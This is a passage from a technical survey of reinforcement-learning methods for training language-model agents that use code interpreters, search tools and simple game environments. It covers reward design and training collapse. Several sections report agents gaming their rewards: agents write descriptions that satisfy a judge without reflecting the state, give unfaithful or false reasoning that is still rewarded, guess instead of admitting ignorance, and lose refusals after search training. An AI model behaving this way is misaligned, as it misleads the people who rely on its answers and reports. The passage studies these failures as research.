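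Ignoring errors can also let them persist. When Shang and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the share of failed tool calls in correct rollouts fell at first but then levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another. They decided against penalising errors because this could lead to reward hacking and discourage exploration early in training. Instead, they generated 32 rollouts per problem and trained on 16, choosing incorrect rollouts at random but favouring correct ones with few failed calls. A correct rollout with errors was less likely to be selected, but it still received the full reward if it was. This method reduced errors, raised accuracy on both AIME sets and shortened the responses.

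### ReTool, SimpleTIR and longer rollouts

ToRL had shown that a model could learn to use code without examples. A month later, *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning began. To make the examples, Feng and colleagues took written solutions, replaced calculations with code and its output, and kept the results that still ended in the right answer. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Feng and colleagues deliberately left out any reward for working code.

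The untrained model scored 26.7% on AIME24. Imitation raised this to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the second stage. A version that imitated text solutions and then trained without an interpreter reached only 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

ReTool's responses became about 40% shorter during reinforcement learning, and by the end nearly 98% of them contained code. Feng and colleagues call this strategic tool use, but using code for almost every problem is little evidence that the model can recognise when code is unnecessary. The reward doesn't encourage it to learn this, because it doesn't penalise unnecessary code when the answer is right.

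Allowing more executions made training unstable when the model had no examples to start from. Xue and colleagues trained a general 7B base model with up to five rounds of code, and ordinary multi-turn training collapsed. They attribute this to the interpreter's output, which can differ greatly from pretraining text. With that output in its context, the model starts to generate improbable tokens, which can cause very large updates, and the problem gets worse with every round. Loss masking doesn't prevent this, because the output stays in the model's context.

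A common symptom is the "void turn", Xue and colleagues' term for a turn in which the model neither completes a code block nor gives an answer. SimpleTIR does not train on any rollout that contains one. The best AIME24 score was 50.5% with this filter and 20.8% without it. Stopping a rollout at its void turn but still training on it gave only 26.1%, so most of the benefit came from not training on these rollouts.

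Excluding failed rollouts from training can also make those failures more common, as Shang and colleagues found when they excluded rollouts that exceeded the length limit. They suspect that many of these rollouts were repetitive, and that without a negative reward the model had no signal to stop repeating itself.

rStar2-Agent's final recipe began with a short imitation stage that taught the model to follow instructions and call tools, but not to reason about mathematics. After 510 steps of reinforcement learning, its AIME24 score rose from 3.3% to 80.6%. It scored 69.8% on AIME25, almost the same as the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Further training made the model collapse, and none of the remedies the researchers tried worked. The researchers think the model may have reached the limit of the abilities it acquired in pretraining.

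The maths training also raised the model's score on GPQA's science questions from 42.1% to 60.9%. It did not help the model use other tools. On BFCL, a test of calling many kinds of software functions, its score fell from 63.1% to 60.8%.

All these results come from fairly small models trained in 2025, and they are useful mainly for comparing training methods. As of late 2026, the strongest models can solve problems much harder than those on the AIME.

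### When the model overrules the interpreter

In the ball problem, the model followed the program's result over its own reasoning. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that models trained to use an interpreter often do the opposite. They used a language model to examine more than 32,000 cases. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the trained model's reasoning contradicted the interpreter's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of model and test set they studied, at least 15% of errors involved a correct output that the model had ignored. In one case, the model first reasoned that the answer was 18, then its code returned the correct answer, 17, but it still answered 18.

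GRPO does little to correct this behaviour because it assigns the same negative advantage to the code that produced the right number and to the sentence rejecting that number.

Xu and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. They calculate the model's confidence in its code from the highest probability it assigned at each token. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to accept the code's output and give an answer. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. ToRL-7B's average score over five test sets rose from 54.8% to 60.0%, and the eight models they tested gained between 4.1 and 7.5 points. The method depends on confidence being a good sign of correctness, but a model can be very confident in a wrong program.

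Another approach is to reward the whole rollout as well as the answer. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this with a learned reward model, because an answer-only reward can credit flawed reasoning that happens to end correctly. This gives more detailed feedback but brings back the risk of errors in a learned reward.

*UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) uses no reference answers in its reward. One model invents problems, a second solves them with Python, and a third writes programs that check the solutions. With a 4B base model, this raised the average score over seven maths test sets from 44.0% to 56.4%, while the best competing method reached 52.7%. The third model earns its reward when its programs accept the second model's original rollouts and reject deliberately altered copies. Some of the originals may be wrong, but a program that accepts them still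 earns that part of the reward.

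## RAGEN: learning over many turns from task success

Search-R1 and ToRL reward an agent for writing the right answer. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which followed a month later, rewards an agent for what happens in an environment, a program that tracks a situation and updates it after each action. For example, the agent succeeds if a box ends up on its target, or if it buys a product that fits a customer's request. The reward depends only on the result, so any sequence of moves that completes the task earns it, and no reference answer is needed. The method does require building an environment in which a program can tell from the state whether the agent succeeded.

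### Four environments and their rewards

Three of the four environments are small games, which Wang and colleagues kept simple and unlike real-world tasks so they could watch an agent learn from scratch.

In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two slot-machine arms called Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 but gives less than Phoenix three times out of four. The agent succeeds if it picks the arm with the higher average, and its only clues are the names and the rewards it gets in training.

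Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. The player can't pull the box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The reward is +1 for a box on its target, +10 for finishing, -1 for a box off its target, and -0.1 for every move.

In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Only a third of its moves go in the intended direction and the rest slip sideways, so it can fail with a good plan or succeed with a bad one. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

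WebShop is the closest of the four environments to real use. The agent gets a request, such as soft decorative pillows in beige latte, 20 by 20 inches, for under $30. It then searches a simulated shop, opens product pages, selects options and buys something. In the sample rollouts, the searches and clicks before the purchase earn no reward. A follow-up by largely the same group, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), lists WebShop's reward as dense and Frozen Lake's as binary, so a partly suitable purchase presumably earns some reward. In all four environments, the agent loses 0.1 reward for a response in the wrong format.

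### StarPO: one reward for the whole trajectory

The agent sees a Sokoban board as rows of symbols, with # for a wall, X for a box and P for the player. Each turn, it writes its reasoning and then one to five moves. The environment carries out the moves and returns the new board. The agent has at most five turns and ten moves in total.

Wang and colleagues call their training framework StarPO, short for State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization. It treats the whole exchange as one unit and maximises

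E[ R(τ) ]

where τ is the trajectory and R(τ) is the sum of the rewards from all its turns. StarPO does not have an update rule of its own and can use either GRPO or PPO.

GRPO compares each trajectory's total reward with those of the other rollouts from the same starting state. If four of 16 Frozen Lake rollouts reach the goal, every token in those four has an advantage of about 1.7, and every token in the other twelve about −0.6. If the agent in one of the four successful rollouts walked straight toward a hole and missed it only by slipping, the update reinforces that move as strongly as the good ones. PPO can in principle give a bad move a lower advantage than a good one in the same rollout.

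As written, StarPO's loss covers every token of the trajectory, including the boards and web pages that the environment returns. Search-R1 masked such text out of its loss from the start. *RAGEN* adds masking only as an extension, which improved results on Sokoban. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same group's later work on agents that see images, attributes the failure of ordinary PPO to the lack of masking.

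The main experiments used Qwen2.5 instruct models, with 0.5 billion parameters for the games and 3 billion for WebShop. Each iteration generated 16 rollouts from each of eight starting states, which the paper calls prompts. Runs lasted at most 200 iterations, or 100 on WebShop, so each run generated at most 25,600 rollouts, a tenth of what Search-R1 used.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents learned faster when every update used fresh rollouts than when five or ten updates shared one batch. Agents trained on Sokoban seemed to do better on unfamiliar versions of the game when the same number of rollouts was spread over more starting states, with four from each, but the evidence for this is weaker. On boards with different symbols, agents trained with four rollouts per state solved 25.4% of puzzles and those trained with 16 solved 21.5%, a difference of ten puzzles out of 256.

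### The Echo Trap

On WebShop, the success rate rose quickly with both algorithms. On Bandit and Sokoban, it rose at first and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on those two games and reached higher scores. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, probably because the slipping makes future rewards hard for PPO's second network to predict.

Before training on the Bandit task, the model compared the names of the two arms, associating dragons with strength and reliability and phoenixes with speed and creativity. By step 150, its reasoning had collapsed, and nearly all its responses were variants of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. The collapse did not show in the reward because Dragon is the better arm.

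Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so a phrasing that happens to come with a reward becomes more common in the next batch. There it earns more rewards, and other ways of reasoning gradually disappear.

The warning signs were clearest in training on Frozen Lake with PPO. At step 40, the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting state dropped sharply. The average reward did not collapse until step 90, when the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the data push the model's parameters to change, also spiked. After such a spike, even a small update can change the model's behaviour drastically, and Wang and colleagues found recovery unlikely.

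The order was similar on Bandit, where the spread reached its low point around step 70, the reward peaked around step 120 and the gradients spiked at step 170. On Sokoban, the spread gave no early warning because it fell together with the average reward near step 10. The gradients spiked only at step 110.

A falling spread can also be a sign of success, because an agent that solves every puzzle has no spread. The training loss doesn't show whether the agent has finished learning or is stuck, since GRPO's advantages average zero within each group and the loss can be close to zero in both cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, therefore recommends tracking both the spread and the share of groups with no spread.

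Another common warning sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, diagnoses a collapse only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising. Training then restarts from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied output.

Entropy can miss a collapse altogether. *RAGEN-2* describes models that still wrote varied reasoning, but whose reasoning no longer depended on the puzzle. The paper explains this with a standard identity:

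H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is the variety among responses to the same input, which entropy monitoring tracks. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. If it falls to zero while H(Z | X) stays high, the model varies its wording but gives the same generic reasoning for every input. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse.

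To detect it, the researchers take a piece of reasoning and compute the probability the model assigns to it after each input in the batch. If the true input gives the highest probability no more often than chance, the reasoning is generic. In experiments, this measure fell before the success rate did. Across training runs, the best version correlated only modestly with the success rate (0.39), but it was a better warning sign than entropy (−0.11 to −0.14).

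### Keeping only prompts with mixed results

StarPO-S, the stabilised version of StarPO, trains only on starting states where the outcome is uncertain. It computes the standard deviation of the rewards across each state's rollouts and keeps the states where it is highest. This drops groups with little variation in reward as well as those with none, whereas DAPO drops only those with none. By default, StarPO-S keeps 25% of the states, or two of the eight, which leaves 32 of the 128 rollouts.

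On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse entirely. Filtering helped GRPO only modestly. It also shortened training because there was less data to train on, though generating the discarded rollouts still took compute. Filtering made little difference on WebShop, where rewards already varied a lot.

StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that each batch can strengthen successful behaviour a little more. Each of these changes delayed the collapse under PPO, so filtering explains only part of StarPO-S's better results.

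*RAGEN-2* offers an explanation for why low reward variance does damage. One part of each update comes from the advantages, and its size is at most a constant times the square root of the reward variance. Another part comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, and is about equally strong for every input. When the variance is near zero, this second part dominates and pushes the reasoning in the same direction for every puzzle.

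GRPO can also magnify trivial differences in reward, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every Sokoban rollout in a group fails, half of them after nine moves and half after ten. Their rewards differ by only 0.1, but their advantages are 1 and −1, so the agent learns to make fewer moves. Filtering groups by the spread of their raw rewards removes such groups.

To test the effect of reward variance directly, *RAGEN-2* ranked Sokoban starting states by it and trained four 3B models, each on a different quarter of the states. The two models trained on the high-variance quarters scored 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two scored 10.7% and 11.0%.

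High variance is useful only if it reflects what the agent did. When the researchers made Frozen Lake more random, filtering helped when chance determined up to half of what happened, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. With GRPO on Frozen Lake, filtering lowered the best score from 70.9% to 67.9%.

Filtering can also remove training signal the agent still needs. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on a 4B model and found that adding DAPO's filter to GRPO lowered success from 57.7% to 46.2% on WebShop and from 62.4% to 49.6% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. According to the researchers, early groups often fail entirely because of formatting errors, and the penalties in those groups teach the model the format.

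They also tried the filter with GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same state as well as whole rollouts. Here the filter raised success on WebShop from 56.6% to 76.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 81.1% to 60.6%. Another option is to make some use of the failures instead of replacing them with new rollouts, as in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026).

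### Success without sound reasoning

Wang and colleagues required the model to reason before every move, but apart from the format penalty, its reward depended only on the outcome. Over 200 steps, the average reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 on Sokoban and from 66 to 18 on Bandit. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, since ReTool's responses also became much shorter while its accuracy rose. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to act without reasoning provide better evidence than length does.

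On Bandit, reasoning clearly helped. The models trained on one pair of arm names and were tested on another. The model that reasoned chose correctly 100% of the time, compared with 81% for the model that did not. When the rewards were swapped so that the names were misleading, it still led by 68% to 56%. On Sokoban, the two models were almost level, at 21.5% and 20.7%. On boards with unfamiliar symbols, the model without reasoning did better, with 26.2% against 18.8%.

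One successful Sokoban rollout shows that the reasoning can have little to do with the result. The player started between two walls, directly below the box. The model wrote that it had reached the target and should push it to the right. Its two moves to the right hit a wall, and its third move, up, pushed the box into the target's row. The model then wrote that the box was on the left, although it was directly above. Its next moves took the player around to the left side of the box and pushed the box onto the target. GRPO gives the false statements in this rollout the same positive advantage as the final push.

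Such statements are easier to check in an environment than for a question with a stored answer, because the environment's program tracks where everything is. *VAGEN* uses this to train a 3B model that takes images as input. The model must describe the current state and predict the next one before it acts. That requirement alone raised the average score over five tasks from 0.67 with free-form reasoning to 0.76. The researchers then used a model judge to compare the descriptions with the true state, rewarded accurate ones and assigned credit turn by turn, which raised the score to 0.82. The responses still became formulaic, and some agents learned generic descriptions that satisfied the judge without reflecting the state.

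*RAGEN* also compares StarPO-S with supervised fine-tuning. A search program solved 1,000 puzzles, and a model trained to imitate the solutions scored 74.6% on Sokoban, while StarPO-S scored 20.3%. On Frozen Lake, where luck matters more, supervised fine-tuning scored 23.0% and StarPO-S 21.8%. If a program can compute good solutions, imitating them may be far more effective than learning from success alone.

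### From toy puzzles to longer tasks

The low scores on the games partly reflect how the games look to a language model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured how well a 1.5B model could predict the symbols on a Sokoban board. The model was about as uncertain as if choosing among 164 equally likely options, although a square has only seven possible values. For the text of ALFWorld and WebShop, the figure was between 6 and 12.

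They then tried two remedies. One was to add the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the board. The other was to let the model play first and train it to describe each state and predict the next, with the environment supplying the correct descriptions. The table gives the 1.5B model's success rates in percent, for a single attempt and for at least one success in eight attempts.

| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | Frozen Lake, one attempt | Frozen Lake, eight attempts |
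|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| Prediction practice, then reinforcement learning with coordinates | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on its first attempt but made it less likely to find a solution within eight attempts, because it had settled on a few routines and stopped exploring. On ALFWorld and WebShop, whose text is more familiar to the model, both success rates rose during training. Coordinates account for most of the gain on Sokoban, and prediction practice accounts for most of the gain on Frozen Lake. However, the effect of coordinates depends on the model, and they lowered a 3B model's single-attempt score on Sokoban from 31.4% to 26.2%.

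In *RAGEN*, larger models (up to 7B on the games and 3B on WebShop) did much better on Bandit and WebShop but only slightly better on Sokoban and Frozen Lake. A model's starting point before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than its size. In *ARLArena*, a newer 4B model first imitated the best of its own rollouts, then trained with ordinary GRPO and solved 83.9% of Sokoban puzzles. The 20% scores in *RAGEN* are therefore a poor guide to what learning from task success can achieve.

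The instability also occurs with larger models and more realistic tasks. *ARLArena* traced collapses on ALFWorld to failed rollouts that the updated policy was already much less likely to produce. Excluding these rollouts from training raised one unstable method's success rate from 25.2% to 76.9%. Deng and colleagues had also linked Search-R1's collapse to updates from failed rollouts.

Other causes come from how developers prepare long rollouts for training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will respond, describes a quick collapse that its developers relate to the Echo Trap. They had cut each trajectory into several training samples that all began with the same long text, and fixed the problem by using only one turn per trajectory. *RTPO* (2026) points to a mismatch between the shortened history an agent may work from during a rollout and the full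 history used to recalculate its token probabilities in training.

Training can be collapsing even while the validation score rises. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), a 4B software-engineering agent's validation score improved from 29.7% to 33.3% while its average number of turns doubled to 76. Degenerate rollouts, the simplest kind being those that ran past 60 turns without solving the task, rose from 23 to 194. The developers rejected that version despite its higher score.

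*RAGEN* stopped every rollout after five turns, so its results don't cover much longer ones. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained 7B and 14B agents with different limits on the number of steps. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, the 7B agent's best-of-eight score rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 steps to about 60% with 30, then levelled off. On BFCL, the test of function calling, a limit of 50 steps made training unstable, and the agent averaged 60.4%, compared with 66.9% with a limit of 15.

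The remedy is to move the limit gradually toward ten steps more than the length that 90% of the agent's recent successful rollouts stay within. With this change, the 7B agent scored 71.6% on BFCL. On AppWorld it averaged 39.5%, compared with 31.1% for a fixed limit of 50.

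## What matching the final answer leaves unmeasured

Even when every training question has a correct stored answer, developers have to decide how much reward to give a wrong answer. Jayadas and colleagues tested how much this matters in September 2026 by training one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with three different rewards and keeping everything else the same. Their best run raised average exact match over seven test sets from 0.092 to 0.352. The exact-match reward did worst, even when the results were scored by exact match.

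### Three ways to score a wrong answer

The first is Search-R1's exact-match reward, and the second is the answer's token-F1 score. The third adds 0.1, as ReSearch does, for a well-formed rollout whose answer would otherwise score 0.

The model trained only on MuSiQue, so six of the seven test sets were new to it. Each reward had three runs with different random seeds, which set the question order and rollout sampling. The runs had different lengths, so the table gives each run's best average exact match within 180 steps, which all nine runs reached. For two of the seeds, it also gives the best average within longer limits.

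| Reward | Seed 42, 180 steps | Seed 43, 180 steps | Seed 43, 230 steps | Seed 44, 180 steps | Seed 44, 312 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.318 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.352 |
| Token-F1 with 0.1 for format | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 0.309 |

At 180 steps, the exact-match reward was last with every seed. In the longest runs it moved slightly ahead of the reward with the format bonus, so the gap may partly be because models learn more slowly with it. If the rewards made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last with all three seeds. The researchers had singled out exact match as the reward to test, but they had not registered a prediction that it would lose. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 1 in 9. They also chose each run's best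 checkpoint using the same test questions on which they report scores, which inflates the scores, perhaps unevenly. This is decent evidence about one small model, but the result could differ for larger ones.

The proposed explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal rewards. Suppose five rollouts answer the Sotomayor question with "President Barack Obama", "Obama", "Michelle Obama", "George Bush" and "Bill Clinton". Exact match scores all five as 0, so every advantage is zero. Token-F1 scores them 0.8, 0.67, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −1.2 and −1.2. The model learns to prefer the right president, but the update also slightly reinforces "Michelle Obama".

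The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, as this explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, larger groups might help as much as partial credit does.

The test rollouts suggest that the exact-match models lost points mostly by failing to answer rather than by answering badly. On the four multi-hop test sets, they failed to finish 22.8% of their rollouts, either because they reached the turn limit or because they gave no readable answer, compared with 12.7% with token-F1 and 5.0% with the added format reward. Among finished rollouts with two searches, the exact-match models scored slightly higher, at 0.386 against 0.378 and 0.341, though this comparison is rough because the groups contain different questions. A wrong answer and no answer both scored 0, so the exact-match reward did little to encourage finishing.

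A higher training reward does not reliably mean more correct answers. With seed 44, the reward that included credit for format had the highest average during training (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate (20.5%), because it gave credit to wrong answers that were correctly formatted.

### When partial credit led to no answers

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO in the Search-R1 set-up and found that token-F1 worked worse as a reward than exact match. The 7B model averaged 0.391 exact match when trained with the token-F1 reward and 0.422 with the exact-match reward. Training with the token-F1 reward also gave a lower token-F1 score, 0.471 against 0.496.

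The model trained on token-F1 answered less and less often during training, but its answers stayed about as accurate. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They argue that the model learned to skip the effort of answering because a missing answer and a wrong one both score 0. That can't be the whole explanation, because it applies at least as well to an exact-match reward. Token-F1 gives many wrong answers a score above 0, so it should encourage the model to answer.

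The fix was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. With these penalties, the token-F1 reward overtook the exact-match reward. It averaged 0.429 at 7B and 0.321 at 3B, where exact match averaged 0.297 and token-F1 without the penalties averaged 0.288.

Neither study explains why the collapse happened in one set-up and not in the other. Jayadas and colleagues' plain token-F1 reward also had no penalty for a missing answer, yet none of their three runs collapsed this way. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, since R1-Searcher found token-F1 better than exact match at 7B. The studies used different training algorithms, model generations and training questions, any of which could matter. In both studies, though, the models trained with the worst reward often gave no answer, and a small bonus or penalty made this less common.

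### Crediting the search that helped

Token-F1 still scores only a rollout's final answer, so a good query gets no separate credit when that answer is wrong. A process reward for retrieval would give the query some credit directly.

In their 2025 follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward of a well-formed rollout with a wrong answer if its retrieved passages contained the reference answer. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets for the base models.

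| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Three of the four models did worse, and the fourth barely changed. Jin and colleagues concluded that retrieval rewards are unnecessary because the reward for the final answer already encourages good queries.

The design of the bonus may be as much to blame. Only rollouts that found the answer but failed to give it received the bonus. In the 7B runs, a wrong answer in the right format already earned 0.4, and the bonus raised that to half the reward for a correct answer. Because the bonus was part of the rollout's single score, it also rewarded the reasoning that led from good evidence to a wrong answer.

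Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, separately tested what to reward and where to apply the reward. They built 14,000 training questions from linked facts and recorded which Wikipedia passages supported each fact. After every search, a program could then calculate coverage, the share of the needed facts the agent had found.

One of their questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search returned passages showing that Naratheinkha reigned in those years and that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. The agent had found two of the three facts it needed, so its coverage was 0.67. A search earns credit only for raising coverage above the previous best, so repeating a successful query earns nothing.

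The researchers trained a 4B model with GRPO and a token-F1 reward for the final answer. In one version, they added the coverage credit to the reward for the whole rollout. In another, they compared each search with other rollouts' searches at the same step and changed the advantage only for the words of the query, so a query that found less than average could lose credit even if the final answer was right. As a control, they shuffled the credit among rollouts, so that the amounts stayed the same but went to the wrong searches.

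| Credit for coverage | Average token-F1, percent |
|---|---|
| None | 51.25 |
| Added to the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Given to the query that earned it | 54.34 |
| Given to queries, but shuffled | 52.22 |

Shuffling removed more than two-thirds of the gain, so it matters which query receives the credit. The researchers also tested a signal based on whether the reference answer appeared in the retrieved text, which is almost the same signal Jin and colleagues used. This signal raised the score to about 53.5 when the right query received the credit, but lowered it to 50.39 when the credit was shuffled.

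Huang and colleagues found that credit for retrieval coverage helped mostly in groups whose final answers already received different scores. Giving it only in tied groups, where all the final answers score the same, lowered performance by 2.27 points compared with giving it everywhere, while giving it only in the other groups lowered performance by 0.32. This suggests that ties are not the main problem with outcome rewards, though the balance could be different with an exact-match reward, which produces more ties than token-F1.

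The credit mainly improved the model's ability to find evidence. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, and the number of questions for which it found every fact rose from 142 to 167. At the same level of coverage, its answers were not consistently better than those of the model trained without the credit.

KnowGPO applies a similar idea to much harder web-search questions. It first breaks each question into single facts, using the reference answer and one successful rollout to fill in the names. After every search during training, a separate language model checks which of these facts the agent has established. KnowGPO then compares searches that started from the same set of known facts, so an easy first search isn't compared with a difficult last one.

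Besides the rise of nearly six points on BrowseComp-ZH, Chen and colleagues report that KnowGPO scored 40.2% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, compared with 35.0% for GRPO. It also gained two points on each of two versions of Xbench, another search test, but those gains could be noise. KnowGPO combines an advantage for the final answer with one for each search. Setting the weight on the search advantage to zero reduces the formula to ordinary GRPO, but a run with that setting scored 28% on the newer Xbench version, while the GRPO run scored 34%. Those two runs were only about a point apart on BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA, so the gains of five to six points there are better evidence that KnowGPO helps.

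The 2026 results mostly narrow the conclusion from 2025. Jin and colleagues showed that one kind of bonus didn't help, and the later work suggests that credit for specific searches can help. The results still disagree slightly, because coverage credit helped by 1.4 points even when Huang and colleagues added it to the whole rollout. This could be because Jin and colleagues gave their bonus only when the answer was wrong, but the models and training questions also differed.

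Comparisons between papers are also risky because the papers may use different document collections. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, a controlled study from May 2026, found that making the collection more complete improved search agents more than switching training algorithms did.

Process rewards also need more than a stored answer. Huang and colleagues needed supporting passages for every fact, and KnowGPO needs a reliable checking model and at least one successful rollout per question. Chen and colleagues note that their method is better suited to questions that break down into a finite list of facts than to open-ended tasks.

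### Correct answers that don't follow from the evidence

A search agent can retrieve a passage, ignore it and answer from memory, and still get full reward under exact match if the answer is right. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures of faithfulness, meaning whether the steps of a rollout fit together. Think-search faithfulness measures whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it. Information-think faithfulness measures whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the retrieved passages. Think-answer faithfulness measures whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

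The table shows HotpotQA results for 7B base models. A model judge scored the first two measures, and a program scored the third by looking for the answer's wording in the last piece of reasoning. The last column shows results for the version of Search-R1 that Jin and colleagues trained with an extra reward for correct format.

| Measure | Search-R1 | ReSearch | Search-R1 with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
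| Think-search | 0.817 | 0.808 | 0.827 |
| Information-think | 0.564 | 0.586 | 0.236 |
| Think-answer | 0.774 | 0.912 | 0.122 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch usually searched for the information their reasoning called for. But in more than 40% of cases, the reasoning after a search didn't use the passages, contradicted them or included claims they didn't support.

The format reward made this much worse but slightly raised the 7B model's exact-match score, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. After receiving passages, the model often described its next search without discussing what it had read. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

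These measures test whether the written steps agree with each other, which helps anyone who has to check an answer. They can't establish that the written reasoning led the model to its answer.

Zhou and colleagues then used faithfulness as a reward in a training method called VERITAS. Their most accurate version added only the information-think score to the exact-match reward, with a weight of 0.05. Calling a large judge for every rollout would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a 14B model on 24,000 judgments from a larger model. The 14B model agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

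Over the seven test sets, average information-think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and exact match from 0.431 to 0.447. Three repeat runs scored between 0.442 and 0.446 on exact match, so the gain in accuracy is small but fairly consistent. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the 14B model supplied both the reward and the scores in this comparison, so some of the increase could come from the policy learning to produce outputs that model scores highly. Faithfulness also rose unevenly, from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

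The timing of the faithfulness reward also mattered. VERITAS starts with exact match alone and gradually adds the faithfulness reward after the first pass through the data. Using both rewards from the start gave a faithfulness score of 0.766 but an exact match score of only 0.433. The paper calls this reward hacking, but accuracy was still level with Search-R1's, so it may be a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy.

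An answer can also agree with the retrieved passages and still rest on weak evidence. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests three search agents on results that contain echoes, pages that repeat a claim without being its original source. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of rollouts with one echo, but in only 20% to 31% with eight, because they stopped searching too early. Training on clean collections never rewards an agent for looking past such pages.

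### Why guessing pays

If an agent can't find the evidence, the most useful response may be "I don't know". Exact match gives that response 0, the same as a wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Any guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. The penalties that Xu and colleagues introduced don't change this, because a model that answers "I don't know" avoids the penalty for not answering but still earns no more than it would for a wrong answer.

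*EchoSpec* provides direct evidence that this kind of training discourages abstention. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence was missing from the document collection. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 steps, that fell to 3–14% across three seeds. The released 7B Search-R1 model also abstained 5 to 15 percentage points less often than its base model on each of the seven usual test sets. *BAPO* (2026) likewise describes search agents trained by reinforcement learning as almost never admitting that they don't know.

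Search training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, as Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

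With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model can use it to decide whether to answer. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at about 67%.

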